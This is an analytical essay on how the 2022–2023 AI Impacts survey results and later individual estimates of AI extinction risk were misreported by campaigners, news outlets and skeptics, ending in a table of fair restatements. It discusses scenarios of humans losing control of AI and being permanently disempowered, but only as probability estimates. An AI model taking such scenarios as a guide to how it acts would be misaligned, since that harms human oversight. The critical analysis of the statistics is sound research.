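In early 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk to heads of institutions and media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. According to a transcript, Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". The first takeaway listed on the center's page about the talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), is almost the same sentence.

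Harris's claim comes from the control question in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. He got the share and the percentage right, but he left out disempowerment and presented the 162 people who answered as AI researchers in general. A corrected sentence would be: "Half of the 162 machine learning authors who answered this question saw at least a 10 percent chance that losing control of AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power."

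Harris also used the extinction question that drew higher answers. The question about AI advances had a median of 5 percent that year, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the difference might only reflect which people got which question. It would have been just as fair to say that half of researchers see at least a 5 percent chance.

The figure also had little to do with the rest of the talk. Harris said the talk was not about "the AGI apocalypse", which Raskin explained as AI improving itself until it is smarter than people and then killing everyone. They called that a real concern, but they had come to warn about companies releasing language models too quickly. Because the figure is an estimate of extinction risk, it is weak evidence about the danger of those releases.

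### Seven hundred academics and an airplane

On March 24, 2023, the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023). They wrote that a survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction "(or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment) from future A.I. systems".

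The essay includes disempowerment, which the talk left out, but its claim is false as written. More than 700 people answered some part of the survey, but only 162 answered the control question. The phrase "from future A.I. systems" better fits the question about AI advances, but the median answer to that question was 5 percent, so fewer than half of the 149 people who answered it can have given 10 percent or more. The essay also overstates the respondents' standing, since a single paper at either of two conferences was enough for an invitation.

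Harris could have made an accurate claim of about the same strength in as few words. On the general impact question, 48 percent of 559 respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The NBC presenter Lester Holt used this result when he interviewed Harris and Raskin. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holt said that nearly half of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction".

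According to Sundin, the physicist Max Tegmark shortened the claim further in TIME, writing that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more. His version leaves out both loss of control and disempowerment.

In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false and asked both publications for corrections. Weiss-Blatt cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that only 81 people had given 10 percent or more. The New York Times essay did need a correction, but 81 out of 162 is half, so the small number is a weaker objection than the omission of disempowerment or the researchers who never replied. Weiss-Blatt also wrote that it was no coincidence that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence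 Research* published its results two years later, together with those of the 2023 survey.

Both the talk and the essay compare AI to a plane and ask whether you would board if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone aboard. The comparison is right that a passenger can have good reason to stay off even if the engineers don't agree. But it makes the estimates sound much better founded than they are. Aircraft engineers know the machine and have test results and crash records for similar planes, while the survey respondents were guessing about systems that nobody had built.

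Sundin suggests that asking AI researchers about these systems is more like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 whether a jumbo jet would be safe. This comparison better describes what the respondents knew, but it gives no reason to think the systems would be safe.

### Press errors in both directions

Press coverage of the larger survey in 2024 introduced new mistakes. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents a median as an estimate the researchers shared. The article's first sentence attributes to "leading AI scientists" a 5 percent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The question about loss of control had a median of 10 percent, so Gizmodo combined the cause from one question with the number from another. It also left out disempowerment. A fair headline would have been "Half of AI researchers in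 survey see at least a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power".

The same article contains an error that makes the results sound less alarming. Gizmodo reports that roughly half of the optimists, meaning respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. In fact, 48 percent of them gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

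Decrypt made a different mistake in 2024 by reading the 5 percent median as the share of researchers who were worried. At least half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more, so this reading makes concern look about ten times rarer than it was among them.

TIME's *Katja Grace*, a short profile from 2024, says that although researchers' views vary widely, "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". But only 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give this research a higher priority, and 8 percent disagreed even with keeping its current priority. The profile correctly reports a harder result, that a majority saw at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

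Some coverage was careful throughout. A Vox article, reposted as *expert survey on ai risk* (2024), concludes that machine learning researchers are "radically unsure" whether powerful AI will be wonderful or catastrophic, and that they disagree about what to do. "Unsure" is a better summary than any single percentage, because most respondents put some probability on both outcomes.

### "No, the experts don't"

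People who want to reassure the public have overstated survey results in the same way. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The magazine later softened the headline to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

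AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes the poll behind the article. In March 2016 a scientific society for AI sent one question to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. It gave them the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied.

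| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni did not ask the fellows whether superintelligence would be dangerous. He inferred their answer by arguing that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The 20 fellows who said "never" presumably did not fear superintelligence, so the poll supports the headline for a quarter of those who replied. It does not show how worried the other 60 were.

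Stuart Russell, who has spent years warning about advanced AI, was one of the 54 who chose "more than 25 years". In their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe point out that the same data would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They add that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

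Dafoe and Russell respond by citing Bostrom's poll of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The poll is much better evidence than Etzioni's because the question was about harm. But it doesn't show how many feared extinction, since someone who expected only mass unemployment could have put the whole 15 percent on "on balance bad".

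In his published response, Etzioni apologises for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He says that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He does not address the objection that the data were about dates.

AI Impacts later made the same kind of mistake about Etzioni's poll that Harris made about AI Impacts' own surveys. It says that Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows and that 67 percent "of them" expected superintelligence in more than 25 years, but the 67 percent is of the 80 who replied.

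More recently, some writers have offered reassurance by treating extinction's low rank among researchers' worries as a low estimate of its risk. Responsible AI UK's article on the UCL survey carries the subheading "What worries AI researchers? Not human extinction." The subheading rests on the 3 percent who named existential risk as their greatest worry. The same reasoning would imply that misinformation doesn't worry researchers, since only 8.8 percent named it. The body of the article is fairer, noting that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" and that more respondents worried about controlling advanced AI.

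In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald answers "they don't", based on the views of ten people. Eight of the ten called an existential threat from AI unlikely or extremely unlikely, one called it likely and one called it "near certain". The eight answers don't contradict the AI Impacts surveys, because a person who puts the risk at 10 percent would also call it unlikely.

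Writers can draw opposite headlines from the same survey. Using the 2022 general impact question, Sundin counts 110 respondents who gave the extremely good outcome at least a 50 percent chance and 50 who gave the extremely bad outcome at least that chance. He jokingly proposes the headline that twice as many researchers expect AI to turn out well as expect it to turn out badly. At least 71 percent of the respondents put both outcomes below 50 percent.

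### Campaigners and the climate comparison

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, lists survey results in its *polls and surveys*. It reports that researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave outcomes as bad as extinction a 14 percent probability, with a median of 5 percent. For 2023, it gives an "average p(doom)" of 14 to 19.4 percent, depending on the wording.

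Each number is correct, but together they suggest that concern rose. The 14 percent for 2022 is the mean on the general impact question. The 2023 range covers only the three extinction questions, which had higher means than the general impact question in both years. It leaves out the general impact question, where the mean had fallen to 9 percent. The 2023 entry also drops the median. A fair entry would be: "In 2023 the mean was between 9 and 19.4 percent and the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question."

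Claims of consensus usually go further than claims about a percentage. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues used a 38 percent minority as part of their case for "a broad consensus".

Field compares doubts about AI risk with the doubts about climate science that delayed climate policy. The comparison works as a warning that dismissing a real danger can do harm, but it describes expert opinion less well. Nearly all the relevant specialists accept that humans are warming the planet, whereas many AI experts are sceptical about extinction risk. In Field's own survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. Field also notes that prominent estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent to Yann LeCun's effectively zero.

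### The individual estimates of September 2026

In September 2026, new figures that did not come from any survey reached a far larger audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. According to Axios, Hubinger said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this within the next decade at over 10 percent.

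News reports presented Hubinger's figure alongside well-known people's figures, some of which were older. The table uses the figures from Axios' two articles on the subject.

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Elon Musk | Around 20% | "p(doom)", without a definition |
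| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "p(doom)", without a definition |
| Yann LeCun | No number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

These numbers can't be averaged into a view of the field, because they refer to different events and reporters quoted these people for being prominent or having said something striking. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave a warning without a number. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment methods, and says that "most people could die" if that happens.

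Hubinger's estimate is also much more pessimistic than the typical survey answer. He puts the risk at over 10 percent within ten years, while the median respondent in 2023 gave 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years. His estimate is easy to confuse with the survey results because 10 percent is also the median answer to the question about control of AI and the threshold in Harris's claim.

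Individual estimates can still be valuable evidence, because someone who works on the safety of a leading company's models may know things that a survey respondent in 2023 could not have known. But their value comes from the reasons behind them, which others can examine, and one person's number doesn't show how many colleagues share it. Grace told TIME that anyone who looks only at "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" gets a quite different picture of the field than the surveys give.

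Some reports attribute the warnings to individual researchers and do not present them as the view of the field. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* attributes the estimate to one researcher. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) says a growing number of legislators called for rules after warnings from two researchers.

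A Care2 petition to the US Senate with more than 29,000 signatures, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, was less careful. It makes a few people's differing estimates sound like a shared one. It also says that Anthropic researchers warned of extinction "by 2030", although Hubinger's figure was for the next decade, which runs to 2036. A fair title would be "A senior Anthropic researcher puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent".

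Axios illustrated its explainer on these estimates with a chart from the study of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are, giving 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 percent for false information. Because the headline was about how AI could kill everyone, a hurried reader might mistake these figures for extinction estimates.

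In the same month, Axios updated the airplane comparison. In its version, Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. This version fits Hubinger's warning better than the original fits the survey, because it describes one insider speaking about machines that don't exist yet.

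### The dispute in Scientific American

In 2024 some AI researchers objected both to the survey and to how people quoted it. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that several questions made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He added that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion, and that he would rather see careful analysis of each risk than a survey about "How much should we worry?" Tim van Erven complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, and said such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems.

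Dietterich's first objection applies to the general impact question but not to the extinction questions, which don't ask respondents to assume anything about future machines. His second is partly right, because even a median of 1 percent would have made an alarming headline, since 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million. But respondents were free to answer zero, and if nearly all of them had, the survey would have been hard to present as alarming.

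Van Erven's complaint is a fair criticism of the AI advances question, which does not specify a mechanism. But a more detailed question could lead respondents to commit the conjunction fallacy, which may already have raised the answers to the control question.

Margaret Mitchell objected that the surveyors had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Including them would have broadened the sample, but nobody knows whether it would have raised or lowered the estimates. Weiss-Blatt said that some researchers resented the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The movement has backed work on extinction risk, including that of AI Impacts.

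Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that this deserves "at least one survey" without excluding other subjects. She didn't expect to satisfy people who object to the movement itself, but said she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. Weiss-Blatt had earlier quoted her in Techdirt as believing that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity", though someone who believes that can still present the opposing arguments well.

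The two sides agree more than the article suggests. Dietterich wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the estimates are rough, and that "urgent more dedicated analysis" is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. The headline, "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", goes further than the critics' evidence, because showing that a survey exaggerates a risk requires knowing either the true risk or the views of the researchers who didn't reply.

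### Fair versions of common claims

The table gives shortened versions of the claims. A "stretched" claim uses a real result but leaves out something that changes its meaning, while a "false" claim misstates the result.

| Claim | What the data support | Fair version |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction from losing control of AI (Harris and Raskin) | Stretched. The result covers only those who replied, and includes disempowerment | About half of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power |
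| Half of over 700 top researchers said so (Harari and colleagues) | False. 162 people answered that question | Half of 162 conference authors said so in 2022, and 51 percent of 661 in 2023 |
| Nearly half see a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome (Lester Holt) | Accurate for respondents in 2022 | The share was 48 percent in 2022 and 38 percent in 2023 |
| Researchers say there is a 5 percent chance of extinction (Gizmodo) | Stretched. The 5 percent is a median of widely varying answers | Half of those who answered gave 5 percent or more to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power |
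| Five percent of researchers are worried (Decrypt) | False. The 5 percent is a probability, not a share of people | At least half of those who answered put the risk at 5 percent or more |
| Researchers all agree on prioritizing safety research (TIME) | False. 30 percent did not want a higher priority | Seventy percent wanted society to give it a higher priority |
| Experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat (Etzioni) | False. The poll asked only about dates | In 2016, 74 of 80 fellows expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or never |
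| AI researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat (Responsible AI UK) | Stretched. The question asked for the greatest worry | Few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry |
| AI insiders put the odds of extinction at 10 percent (Care2) | Stretched. Individuals gave different figures for different events | One senior Anthropic researcher puts the odds above 10 percent within a decade |
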